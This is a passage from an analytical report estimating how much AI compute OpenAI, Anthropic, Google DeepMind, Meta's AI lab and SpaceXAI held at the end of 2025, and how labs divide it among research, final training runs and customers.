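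Epoch AI allows for this by using a wide range, 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts, with a median of 1,377 megawatts. It then needs to know how much computing power Anthropic gets from each megawatt. The lab uses Amazon's Trainium2 as well as NVIDIA chips and Google's TPUs, so NVIDIA's sales mix won't do. Epoch AI estimates that Trainium2s drew 52% of Anthropic's power and provided 754 H100e per megawatt. NVIDIA chips and TPUs are close enough in efficiency to treat as one group, at 977. After a 1% adjustment for uncertainty in the Trainium2 figure, the average is:

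0.52 × 754 × 1.01 + 0.48 × 977 = 865 H100e per megawatt

Multiplying 1,377 megawatts by 865 gives 1.19 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million. The Trainium2 share is a guess, but raising it from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%, from 1.3 million to 1.11 million. The 1.4 gigawatts matters far more, because any error in it changes the estimate by the same percentage.

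Spending data suggest that the memo's estimate of Anthropic's power may be too high. The memo put it at about 74% of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported spending of $6.8 billion in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. The gap is more puzzling because OpenAI had a motive to understate its rival, and correcting for that bias would raise the estimate further.

One explanation, which the prospectus supports, is that Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year. Tom's Hardware gives compute spending of $2.33 billion for the first half of 2025, which leaves $5.0 billion for the second half. Spending then rose to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, a summary of Fortune's reporting on the prospectus, puts $5.6 billion of that in the second quarter, which leaves about $3.35 billion for the first. Interpolating between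 these periods gives a spending rate of roughly $12 billion a year at the end of December 2025.

OpenAI was also growing quickly, so Anthropic's growth late in 2025 doesn't explain the gap between them. OpenAI expected its compute bill for 2026 to reach $50 billion, according to testimony by Greg Brockman, its president. If its spending rose smoothly from $16.3 billion in 2025 towards that total, it was spending at a rate of about $27 billion a year by the end of December, and Anthropic was still spending only 44% as much.

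Cheaper chips are a better explanation. If the power-based estimates are right, Anthropic was paying about $1.15 per H100e-hour and OpenAI about $1.77. It is plausible that Anthropic paid a third less, because it used so many Trainiums and TPUs, but nobody outside the companies has seen the contracts. SemiAnalysis found that three-year rentals of NVIDIA chips cost between $1.30 and $1.60 per H100e-hour in August 2025. At those prices, $12 billion a year would rent about 860,000 to 1.05 million H100e. That is below Epoch AI's median but inside its interval, so the two kinds of evidence are compatible if Anthropic had around a million H100e, perhaps a little more.

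### What Project Rainier can confirm

Anthropic's largest site allows a check that doesn't rely on OpenAI's memo or rental prices. The site is part of Project Rainier, a group of data centres that Amazon is building for Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that the project's Indiana campus held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or 470,000 H100e, and had more than 600 megawatts of IT power. Anthropic is probably the only user, or nearly the only one. A second Amazon site, in Mississippi, had about 200,000 H100e. At least one industry analyst attributes that site to Anthropic too, but the evidence is weaker. Epoch AI concludes that Anthropic had 500,000 to 700,000 H100e across the two campuses.

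The power-based estimate implies about 540,000 H100e of Trainium2, so it fits. It is also consistent with Amazon's total of 1.4 million Trainium2s, which would draw about 1.2 gigawatts. If half of Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts went to Trainium2, the lab was using 58% of Amazon's Trainium2s, a believable share for the largest outside customer.

Evidence from Rainier can't confirm the other half of the estimate, about 650,000 H100e of NVIDIA chips and TPUs rented from Amazon and Google. Those chips are in data centres that also serve other customers, and satellite photographs can't show which customer is using which chips. If Anthropic had only half as many of these chips as Epoch AI thinks, its total would be about 860,000 H100e. The evidence from Rainier makes a total below 500,000 very unlikely, but it helps little in choosing between 900,000 and 1.3 million.

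A similar check wouldn't have worked for OpenAI in 2025, because its chips were spread over more sites. The only working campus in its Stargate programme, in Abilene, Texas, was less powerful than Rainier's Indiana campus even in 2026.

Epoch AI is nearly certain that OpenAI had more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, although the intervals for the two estimates overlap. OpenAI had raised about 50% more money that year and spent more than twice as much on compute. Anthropic's growth rate is less certain. Its estimated compute rose 5.7-fold in a year, from 209,000 to 1.19 million H100e, but the first figure is based on spending and the second on power. Using spending for both dates gives four- to fivefold growth, which is still as fast as OpenAI's or slightly faster, but doesn't show that Anthropic was catching up quickly.

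### Capacity in 2026

The figures for 2026 are mostly plans and forecasts, and they differ. In its memo, OpenAI predicted that Anthropic would have 3 to 4 gigawatts by the end of the year. In November, The Indian Express reported, citing two people familiar with Anthropic's plans, that it expected to have more than 3.5 gigawatts in 2026 and aimed to double that in 2027. Parekh relays a projection of 5 gigawatts from the construction newsletter Measured AI. In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts for each of the two labs.

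| Lab | Capacity in 2026 | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3–4 GW | OpenAI, in its memo (Kim) |
| Anthropic | more than 3.5 GW | two people who know its plans (The Indian Express) |
| Anthropic | 5 GW | Measured AI (Parekh) |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 5–6 GW each | outside forecasters (Epoch AI) |

The choice between IT power and facility power could account for much of the disagreement over Anthropic. At the ratio of the Louisiana campus, a lab with 5 gigawatts of facility power has 3.7 gigawatts of IT power, which would match what the insiders said. The insiders' figure deserves more weight because it is the most recent and comes from people who know the plans. In April, OpenAI's prediction looked like an attempt to belittle a rival, but the insiders' figure has made it one of the more believable estimates in the table.

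If 3.5 gigawatts is IT power, Anthropic is adding about 2.1 gigawatts in 2026. This would bring its total to about 3.0 million H100e if the new capacity were as efficient as its 2025 fleet, or about 3.7 million if all of it were as efficient as NVIDIA's GB200.

Anthropic's spending gives a rough idea of how much compute it was renting by the middle of 2026. It spent $5.6 billion in the second quarter, an annual rate of $22.4 billion. Prices for chip time had risen by about 30% in 2026, and Anthropic was filling gaps with short-term capacity, which usually costs more. At $1.30 to $2.10 per H100e-hour, it was renting between 1.2 and 2.0 million H100e. Known additions suggest a figure in the upper half of that range. Rainier's Indiana campus grew by about 200,000 H100e in the first half of the year, and a data centre that Anthropic began renting from SpaceX in May added about 280,000 more. Added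 to December's 1.19 million, these bring the total to nearly 1.7 million.

Brockman's $50 billion is roughly triple what OpenAI spent in 2025. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's computing power to more than triple, because each dollar buys more every year. In April, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of 10 gigawatts in the United States years ahead of schedule, but The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that this includes capacity under contract. Three of the 10 gigawatts came from deals signed in the previous 90 days. Comparing the 10 gigawatts with the 1.9 gigawatts of 2025 would suggest fivefold growth in four months, even though most of the new data centres weren't yet running.

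The power method will also be harder to apply to OpenAI's 2026 fleet. Epoch AI could assume an NVIDIA mix for 2025, but Friar (2026), in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, lists Amazon, AMD, Broadcom and Cerebras among the company's suppliers. In March, OpenAI planned to install about a gigawatt of NVIDIA's new Rubin chips later in the year, its head of industrial compute told Bass and Ghaffary, in *Sachin Katti*. That is about 3.5 million H100e, twice OpenAI's total at the end of 2025. Whether those chips come into use in December or the following March could change the year-end estimate by more than all the other uncertainties combined.

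## Compute in use at labs inside larger companies: Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI

Parent companies own most of the chips used by Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) and SpaceXAI, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs. Nobody publishes a bill from Google to DeepMind, and a parent company's total stock of chips is a poor measure of how much compute its lab uses. Google owned nearly three times as much compute at the end of 2025 as OpenAI used, but DeepMind may well have had less than OpenAI.

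Much of the difference goes to Google Cloud's customers. Google and Meta also run recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos and ads each user sees. Meta's are large transformers, like the models behind chatbots, and it trains them on thousands of GPUs. Recommender systems are very profitable. Meta's advertising business brings in over $200 billion a year, and Meta credits AI recommendations with much of a 30% rise in time spent on Instagram videos.

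Epoch AI therefore estimates the compute of DeepMind and MSL in three steps:

lab's compute = chips the parent owns × share already running × lab's share of the running chips

Neither company publishes its lab's share of the company's compute, and that share is hard to define. Epoch AI counts inference for the lab's models, even when another division runs the product, but not compute used for core business such as advertising. However, DeepMind's researchers may also work on systems that support advertising, and Epoch AI has no firm rule for models that generate images or video.

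### Splitting Google's chips

Epoch AI divides Google's compute between Google Cloud and the rest of the company, then assigns DeepMind a share of each part. Cloud rents out chips and also sells access to DeepMind's Gemini models, so some of its compute belongs in DeepMind's total. The rest of Google runs DeepMind's research and the consumer versions of Gemini, along with search, advertising, YouTube and much else.

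| Input | Median | 90% interval | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips Google owns | 4.98 million H100e | 4.25–5.85 million | estimate from chip sales |
| Share running | 69% | 55–88% | estimate from the deployment lag |
| Cloud's share of Google's AI compute | 50% | 45–55% | company statement |
| DeepMind's share of the Cloud half | 35% | 20–61% | guess |
| DeepMind's share of the other half | 57% | 40–81% | guess |

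The first two rows give about 3.42 million H100e running. The rest is simple arithmetic:

DeepMind's fraction = 0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57 = 0.46

DeepMind's compute = 3.42 million × 0.46 = 1.57 million H100e

Epoch AI's simulation gives a median of 1.58 million and a 90% interval of 1.01 to 2.55 million. The interval is wide partly because Epoch AI assumes that the two guesses tend to be wrong in the same direction. If DeepMind has a larger share of Cloud than expected, it probably has a larger share of the rest too.

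Cloud's share, about half, is the only input that comes directly from the company, and it is a forecast. Google's parent company, Alphabet, planned to spend $75 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and its chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said she expected about half of the AI compute to go to Cloud, according to a conference transcript from Alphabet (2025). On Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, in February 2026, she forecast "just over half" for 2026. She didn't say whether she was measuring dollars, electricity or computing power.

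She may also have meant only the new chips. The older ones could then have been divided differently, but that would change DeepMind's fraction very little. Epoch AI estimates that Google bought almost three quarters of its 4.98 million H100e during 2025. If Cloud got half of those but only 30% of the older chips, it would have about 45% of the whole stock, and DeepMind's fraction would rise from 46% to 47%.

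The guesses affect the estimate much more. Raising DeepMind's assumed share of the internal half from 40% to 81%, with everything else fixed, increases the estimate from 1.28 million to 1.98 million H100e. Raising its assumed share of the Cloud half from 20% to 61% has nearly the same effect.

### Evidence for the two guesses

Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's share of the Cloud half by comparing Google with its competitors. The investment firm Menlo Ventures ranks Anthropic first in sales of AI models to businesses, followed by OpenAI and then Google. Epoch AI doesn't trust the exact market shares but agrees with the order. Anthropic probably used less than a million H100e for all its inference at the end of 2025, so Google probably needed less than that to serve Gemini to businesses. Cloud had roughly 1.6 to 2 million H100e, which suggests that DeepMind's share was below half.

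If 35% of the 1.71 million H100e in Cloud serves Gemini, about 1.1 million would remain for outside customers, which is plausible. Anthropic rented an estimated 650,000 H100e of NVIDIA chips and TPUs from Google and Amazon combined, so the portion from Google would fit easily within that amount.

DeepMind's internal compute can be roughly estimated from an expense that Alphabet reports as "Alphabet-level activities". This was $16.76 billion in 2025 and consisted mostly of shared AI research and development, but also included legal costs and philanthropy. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development that year. DeepMind probably gets more computing power for its money than OpenAI, because it mainly uses TPUs and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI thinks DeepMind's cost may be under $1 per H100e-hour. If half of the expense paid for compute at $1 per H100e-hour, DeepMind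 had about a million H100e for research and training alone.

A million H100e would be 58% of the internal half, while Epoch AI assumes 57% for DeepMind's research and consumer products together. The consumer products also need a lot of compute. An analyst on Alphabet's earnings call put the Gemini app at 750 million monthly users, and Gemini also generates the AI summaries in Google Search. The 57% therefore looks low, but the million depends on a guess that half the money was spent on compute, and Epoch AI suspects that a million is too high.

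SemiAnalysis estimated that about 40% of all Google's compute went to DeepMind's training, which presumably includes research. That is hard to reconcile with Ashkenazi's split, because training would then take up 80% of the internal half, leaving only 20% for the Gemini app, search, advertising, YouTube and everything else. If SemiAnalysis is right and DeepMind also has 35% of the Cloud half, its total is at least 57% of Google's running compute, or nearly 2 million H100e. That is more than OpenAI's estimated 1.74 million, but within Epoch AI's interval for DeepMind.

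Google's other businesses are the main reason to doubt such a high figure. Its advertising revenue is similar to Meta's, and Meta probably uses around 800,000 H100e for work outside its AI lab. If Google needed the same amount for advertising and recommendations, at most about 900,000 H100e, or 53% of the internal half, would have been left for DeepMind. This is only a rough check, because the Meta figure also depends on a guess, but it shows why Epoch AI didn't choose 80%.

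### Competition for chips inside Google

DeepMind's share can also change from month to month. Ashkenazi said at another conference that Alphabet mostly uses TPUs internally and moves capacity to wherever it is needed (Alphabet, 2026). Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told Bloomberg that at Google "every TPU has three suitors" (*Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Andrew Dai, who worked in Google's AI lab, said in the same story that he left because he didn't expect to get enough computing power for a project on understanding images. Google replied that it balances the needs of current customers against long-term research.

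Even very senior researchers have lost chips. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, a pioneer of modern language models. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's allocation in favour of another project, and that he left for OpenAI soon afterwards. Neither case shows that DeepMind as a whole lost compute, because Dai's idea was competing with Gemini, which is also DeepMind's work, and the project that gained from Shazeer's cut may also have been DeepMind's.

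Some signs suggest that the balance moved towards Cloud in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* argues that Gemini and Google Cloud had been competing for compute and that Cloud won. Cloud's third-quarter revenue was $30.7 billion, 103% higher than a year earlier, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter*. Part of that growth may have come from higher prices, since the cost of renting an H100 for a year rose by 60% over roughly the same period. Google's total stock of chips was also growing quickly, so DeepMind could have gained chips even if its share fell. Applying the 46% to Google's 2026 stock assumes that the split stayed the same, though several people inside and outside the company thought it had changed.

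### Meta Superintelligence Labs

Meta has no large cloud business, so the only split needed is between MSL and the rest of the company. Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned 2.31 million H100e at the end of 2025 (1.84 million from NVIDIA and 460,000 from AMD). About 74% of this, or 1.72 million, was running. Epoch AI's median estimate of MSL's share is 52%, with an interval of 33 to 81%. At the median, MSL used about 892,000 H100e of the chips Meta owns.

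Epoch AI then adds chips that Meta rented. In 2025 Meta signed contracts with CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius (another cloud company) that will eventually cost it $7 billion to $8 billion a year, but little of this capacity seems to have been running by December. CoreWeave had about $2 billion of revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, accounted for 65% of it, and no other customer reached 10%. Meta was therefore paying CoreWeave less than $200 million a quarter, which is at most about a third of the contract's full rate. Epoch AI gives a 25% chance that Meta was renting nothing at the end of 2025. Its median estimate is that Meta was spending $1.06 billion a year on rented chips, enough for about 91,000 H100e at $1.34 per H100e-hour, and it assigns all of them to MSL. The final estimate is 996,000 H100e, with an interval of 606,000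 to 1.64 million.

Epoch AI calls the 52% figure rough, and the evidence for it is thin. Commentators on a podcast in mid-2025 thought 50 to 60% of Meta's GPUs ran recommender systems. SemiAnalysis attributes about half of the compute Meta added in 2025 to MSL. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised the lab "by far the greatest compute per researcher", but a small lab could have the most compute per researcher with fewer chips than its rivals.

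Meta said in early 2025 that most of its capital spending that year would go to its core business. The lab could still have had more than half of the chips, because the core business also buys things that have nothing to do with AI. Suppose 70% of the spending was on AI and the core business got 51% of the total. The core business's share would include all of the 30% that wasn't for AI, leaving 21% of the total for recommender systems. That is 30% of the AI spending, so the lab could have had the other 70%.

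### SpaceXAI

SpaceXAI is easier to estimate because almost all its chips were at two known sites near Memphis, Tennessee, and SpaceX has disclosed a good deal about them. Colossus 1 had 200,000 Hopper GPUs and 30,000 Blackwells at the end of 2025. The first part of Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB200s. At one H100e per Hopper and 2.53 per Blackwell, that comes to:

200,000 + (30,000 + 110,000) × 2.53 = about 554,000 H100e

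Epoch AI assumes the lab used all of this, which is reasonable for 2025 because SpaceX only began renting out parts of Colossus in 2026.

Another 110,000 Blackwells were running at Colossus 2 by April 2026, and Epoch AI gives a one-in-three chance that some of them had started by the end of December 2025. Its satellite-based estimate for January includes only the original 110,000.

The lab also had some chips elsewhere, mostly rented. It trained its Grok 2 model on 20,000 H100s from Oracle in 2024, which would cost about $350 million a year at $2 per chip per hour. SpaceX's listing documents show that its spending on "infrastructure" and "cloud computing" rose by about $1.8 billion in 2025, but they don't separate the two, and networking equipment and buildings probably account for much of the increase. Epoch AI allows 30,000 to 120,000 H100e for other sites and rented chips, which is small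 next to Colossus even at the top of the range.

Epoch AI has published two totals, with medians only 3% apart. Its methodology gives 635,000 H100e, with an interval of 587,000 to 787,000, while its launch post for the same data gives 615,000, with an interval of 551,000 to 700,000. The post's figures may come from a different version of the model, because the low end of their interval is below the 554,000 that the methodology treats as a minimum. The changelog lists only the initial release on 3 September 2026, so it doesn't explain the difference. The methodology's figure is better to use because every step behind it is public.

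### Did the five labs use half the world's compute?

These are the estimates for the end of 2025. The last column divides the top of each interval by the bottom.

| Lab | Main evidence | H100e (median) | 90% interval | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | power it disclosed | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | guessed share of Google's chips | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 2.5 |
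| Anthropic | OpenAI's estimate of its power | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | guessed share of Meta's chips | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI | chips at known sites | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | 1.3 |

The medians add up to roughly 6.1 million H100e. The labs' share of the world's compute depends on how many of the 20 million H100e sold by then were running:

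| World total | What it counts | Five labs' share |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | all chips sold | 31% |
| 16 million | chips running, if installation takes one quarter | 38% |
| 12 million | chips running, if installation takes two quarters | 51% |

The 31% is the least useful of these because it compares chips that labs were using with a total that includes chips not yet installed. Between the other two, allowing one extra quarter for installation raises the share from well under half to just over half.

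The 51% is too high because it combines a two-quarter installation lag for the world with estimates for DeepMind and MSL based on a lag of about one quarter. With a two-quarter lag, Google and Meta would also have had fewer chips running. At the bottom of Epoch AI's ranges for the share running (55% at Google and 62% at Meta), DeepMind would have about 1.26 million H100e and MSL about 840,000. The five labs would then have 5.7 million of the 12 million, or 47%.

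The median of a sum also tends to be a little higher than the sum of the medians, because most of these estimates have more room for error above the median than below it. This happens within Meta's estimate, where 892,000 and 91,000 add up to 983,000 but the simulation's median is 996,000. For the five labs together, the effect is probably around 100,000 H100e, much smaller than the uncertainty in the total. If the five errors are independent, the total is probably between 5 and 7.5 million. The top of that range would be only 47% of 16 million, but well over half of 12 million.

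In May 2026, Epoch AI wrote that the five labs' combined share was "probably still under half". It put OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at 20 to 30% of the world's running compute and the labs at Google and Meta at roughly 15%. The September figures give 22 to 30% for the first group and 16% for Google and Meta's labs with a one-quarter lag. This agreement is weak confirmation, since the same organisation made both sets of estimates from much the same evidence, but "probably under half" also fits the later numbers. A share over half requires a lag near two quarters and a further addition, such as counting the chips that Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models. Those could add 400,000 H100e and raise the 47% to about 51%.

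The rest of the world's compute isn't all available for frontier AI. Google and Meta were using much of it to serve cloud customers and make recommendations. Some is used by smaller developers of language models, by companies that run models anyone can download, and for work on images, video, biology and robotics. Microsoft and Amazon also develop their own large models, but Epoch AI doesn't know how much compute they use to do so.

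### Which lab had the most?

We can't tell from the intervals whether OpenAI or DeepMind had more compute, because DeepMind's runs from well below OpenAI's to well above it. If we treat each estimate as an independent bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with the published median and interval, there is about a 40% chance that DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI and about an 80% chance that it had more than Anthropic.

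The probability that Anthropic had more compute than MSL is about two thirds, too low to rank them confidently. The evidence that MSL did not have the most compute is stronger. Even if Meta had given the lab every chip it had running and every chip it rented, MSL would have had about 1.8 million H100e, barely more than OpenAI. SpaceXAI was probably fifth. The estimate of its compute is fairly precise, so it could have been fourth only if MSL was near the bottom of its range, which has about a one in ten chance.

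Whether OpenAI or DeepMind ranks first depends almost entirely on how much of Google's running compute went to DeepMind. The estimated share is 46%, and at 51% DeepMind would have matched OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e.

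## How a lab divides its compute among research, training and customers

OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 and used only some of them to train its next model. Labs also use their chips to test ideas, serve customers and run models for their own staff. The training run that produces a released model usually takes a small part of a lab's total compute, and that part can shrink while the total grows.

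Epoch AI's term "final training run" covers pre-training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text, and post-training, which shapes how the model behaves. It leaves out experiments, models that the lab trains but never releases, and generating synthetic data (training material written by other models).

Labs use inference to serve customers and staff, and also for reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. A lab could therefore spend half its chip time generating text but much less than half serving customers. Anthropic counts internal use as research and development in its accounts, so outsiders can't separate it from its other research and development.

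### OpenAI's bill for 2024

The best public breakdown starts from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. They listed the year's spending as $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. The research figure, however, was one year's portion of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumes two years, which raises research compute to $2 billion and the total to $6.8 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates research from training, so Epoch AI adds them together to get $5 billion for R&D, or 74% of the total.

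Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final runs for models that OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and March 2025. The window is later than the spending year because labs finish training a model some time before they release it. For GPT-4.5, the largest of these models, the calculation is:

cost = number of chips × hours × price per chip-hour

Epoch AI's ranges are 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Epoch based the chip range partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. The geometric means of the ranges are 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12. Together they give 185 million chip-hours and a cost of about $390 million.

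Epoch AI had less evidence about the hardware used to train the other models, so it estimated their total training operations and converted those into dollars. GPT-4o, for example, probably took between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the chips ran at 30% of their 16-bit peak and each cost $2 an hour, a training run in the middle of that range would cost around $40 million. The o-series reasoning models started from existing models, and Epoch AI assumes that this further training took 1 to 30% as much compute as the original model.

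OpenAI's final training runs cost about $480 million in total, or 9.6% of its R&D compute spending. The company's "training" category was six times as large, so most of the spending it calls training didn't go into a released model.

The finding that final runs were a minority is solid, though the exact percentage is uncertain. Setting all three GPT-4.5 inputs to the top of their ranges raises the model's estimated cost to $1.2 billion, still less than a quarter of the $5 billion. If OpenAI was spreading its research costs over three years instead of two, the share for final runs falls to 8%. The investor documents included projections for the last quarter of 2024, but OpenAI's revenue and reported losses that year are consistent with a compute bill of roughly this size.

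Two Chinese developers have since provided a comparison. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and they publish most of their models, which makes the final runs easier to estimate. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, applied much the same method to both:

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
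|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai all spent most of their R&D compute on something other than final training runs. Companies behind the frontier may spend a higher share on final runs, because they can read what others have published, or train on text from their models, and so skip many failed experiments. Three companies are too few to show whether this is true. MiniMax's share is higher than OpenAI's, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude for training, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's higher share also depends heavily on one uncertain estimate, for its video model Hailuo 02. Leaving out the Hailuo models' training gives 12.2%, although that is too low because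 the R&D total still includes work on Hailuo.

### OpenAI in 2025

OpenAI's compute spending shifted towards customers in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about $8 billion, half of the year's total, went to R&D. OpenAI reported $19 billion in R&D expenses, more than twice that estimate, so a company's R&D expenses are a poor measure of its R&D compute.

Applying each year's split to the chips OpenAI had at the end of that year gives about 280,000 H100e for R&D in 2024 and 870,000 in 2025. R&D compute roughly tripled, while OpenAI's total grew 4.5-fold. Using the total to measure growth in research capacity would have overstated that growth by about half. The true gap may be larger, because the customers' share was probably above half by December if it rose all year.

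GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI, even though OpenAI's R&D spending was rising steeply that year. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI was getting good results from post-training but faced competitive pressure to release a model before it had time to scale that up. Epoch AI expects the final runs of later models to use more compute again. GPT-5 may still have taken more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included.

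### Anthropic in the first half of 2026

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, carries a warning on its cover that the information is incomplete and may change. Anthropic reports its total compute spending and its cost of revenue, which is mainly the cost of running Claude for paying customers. Tom's Hardware calculated the rest:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Whose figure |
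|---|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | Anthropic |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | Anthropic |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | Tom's Hardware |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | Tom's Hardware |
| Paying customers' share of compute, at most | 44% | 27% | Tom's Hardware |

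Subtracting paying customers and the highest estimate for free users from the $8.95 billion total leaves $5.93 billion, or 66%. Paying customers account for at most 27% ($2.38 billion divided by $8.95 billion). This is an upper limit, presumably because cost of revenue can include expenses other than compute. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* gives the same totals for both half-years. Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder* cites a Financial Times figure of about 25% of capacity for paying customers, which is close to the 27% but may come from the same prospectus.

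Anthropic's split moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI's, toward R&D. In a year, its spending on compute for R&D rose about fivefold and its spending on compute for customers rose 2.3-fold, so growth in its total understates growth in its R&D compute.

This is surprising for a company that says it is short of capacity and was keeping an estimated 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs. It could presumably have sold more by giving customers more chips. The podcaster Dwarkesh, in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, suggests that labs hold back because they expect today's models to look poor within a year and want revenue mainly to persuade investors to pay for training better ones. He thinks OpenAI now spends close to half of its compute budget, or more, on inference, whereas Anthropic spent at most about a third on paying and free users combined.

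OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, but the labs' different splits may have left them with similar amounts for R&D. If Anthropic was already using two thirds of its 1.19 million H100e for R&D, that was around 790,000, compared with OpenAI's 870,000. The difference is far smaller than the error in either estimate, so it isn't clear which lab had more compute for R&D.

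Anthropic's split has probably shifted again since June, with a larger share of spending going to customers. Demand outran the capacity Anthropic had booked in advance, and it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity to keep up, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You, puts the company's compute spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter, more than in the whole first half.

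### Why a share of dollars isn't a share of chips

All these splits measure money, and labs pay very different prices for the same computing power. Anthropic paid significantly more for short-term capacity than for capacity under long contracts. Dwarkesh cites a report that Google pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 Blackwell GPUs, about twice the going rate for short rentals. That is $11 per chip-hour, or about $4.40 per H100e-hour, while OpenAI was paying an estimated $1.77 per H100e-hour at the end of 2025.

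A lab's split of spending can differ from its split of computing power if some of its chips cost more per unit of computing power than others. Suppose a lab spends 27% of its compute budget on serving customers. If the chips serving them cost twice as much per unit of computing power as the research chips, customers get only about 15% of the computing power. If the research chips cost twice as much instead, customers get 42%. The gap between the two splits is probably smaller for Anthropic, which manages its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". If its accountants charge every workload a similar average price, the two splits will be close.

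The price of chip time matters more for the estimate of OpenAI's final runs. OpenAI's fleet grew from about 103,000 to 386,000 H100e during 2024. If it grew at a constant percentage rate, it averaged 214,000, or 1.9 billion H100e-hours over the year. A bill of $6.8 billion then comes to about $3.60 per H100e-hour, but Epoch AI priced GPT-4.5's run at around $2.10. If R&D had 74% of the chip time, GPT-4.5 alone used 13% of that, and all the final runs used around 16%, compared with 9.6% in dollars. The 16% depends on a fleet estimate for 2023 that is too rough to make it a better figure than 9.6%. Final runs are a minority by either measure, but "a tenth" may be too low.

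### One run and the whole fleet

A single training run can use a small share of a company's compute. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, a frontier-scale model released in 2024, on 16,000 H100s. Late that year it built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's total AI compute at the time was 500,000 to 800,000 H100e, so the new cluster held roughly 15% of it, and the 16,000 chips used for Llama 3 would have been 2 to 3%. Llama 3's share was higher during training, because Meta had fewer chips then. By the end of 2025 Meta owned 2.31 million H100e, and the 100,000-chip cluster made up only 4% of that.

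Using Meta's entire stock of AI chips to estimate the compute behind Llama would have given a figure at least 30 times too high. Much of the difference was due to Meta's recommender systems. But even the frontier cluster, with 100,000 chips, had six times as many as Meta had used for Llama 3.

A training run's share of a lab's compute can be much larger while the run lasts than over a whole year. GPT-4.5 probably trained from May to September 2024, when OpenAI had the equivalent of around 200,000 H100s. A cluster of 63,000 H100s would have been nearly a third of that, and the ends of Epoch AI's range give 20 to 50%. The run used only about a tenth of OpenAI's chip time for the year, because it lasted four months and the fleet kept growing.

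### Peak and achieved speed

To get from chips and days to the operations that went into a model, one also needs the share of peak speed that the chips achieved. The usual measure of that share is model FLOP utilisation (MFU):

MFU = operations the model's training requires ÷ (chips × seconds × peak operations per second)

Labs seldom publish this figure, so outsiders assume one. Denain and Wu use 15 to 35% for pre-training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. They assume less for reinforcement learning because generating text uses the hardware less efficiently. Their main text gives 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning, but their appendix gives 1 to 10%, which suggests that people outside the labs know little about the true figure.

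Lowering the assumed MFU from 35% to 15% makes any cost estimate based on the number of operations 2.3 times as high. It doesn't affect the GPT-4.5 estimate, which is based on the number of chips and days.

Experiments probably achieve less than final runs. Researchers wait between jobs, fix bugs and restart runs that have failed, and the chips do little in the meantime. Final runs therefore account for a larger share of operations than of spending. If they get 10% of the chip time at 30% utilisation and everything else in R&D averages 15%, a figure chosen for illustration, then:

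final runs' share of operations = (0.10 × 0.30) ÷ (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.15) = 18%

The number format can introduce another factor of two, because Denain and Wu measure most of their runs against the 16-bit peak, which is half the 8-bit peak used for H100e. A run at 30% of its 16-bit peak reaches only 15% of the 8-bit peak.

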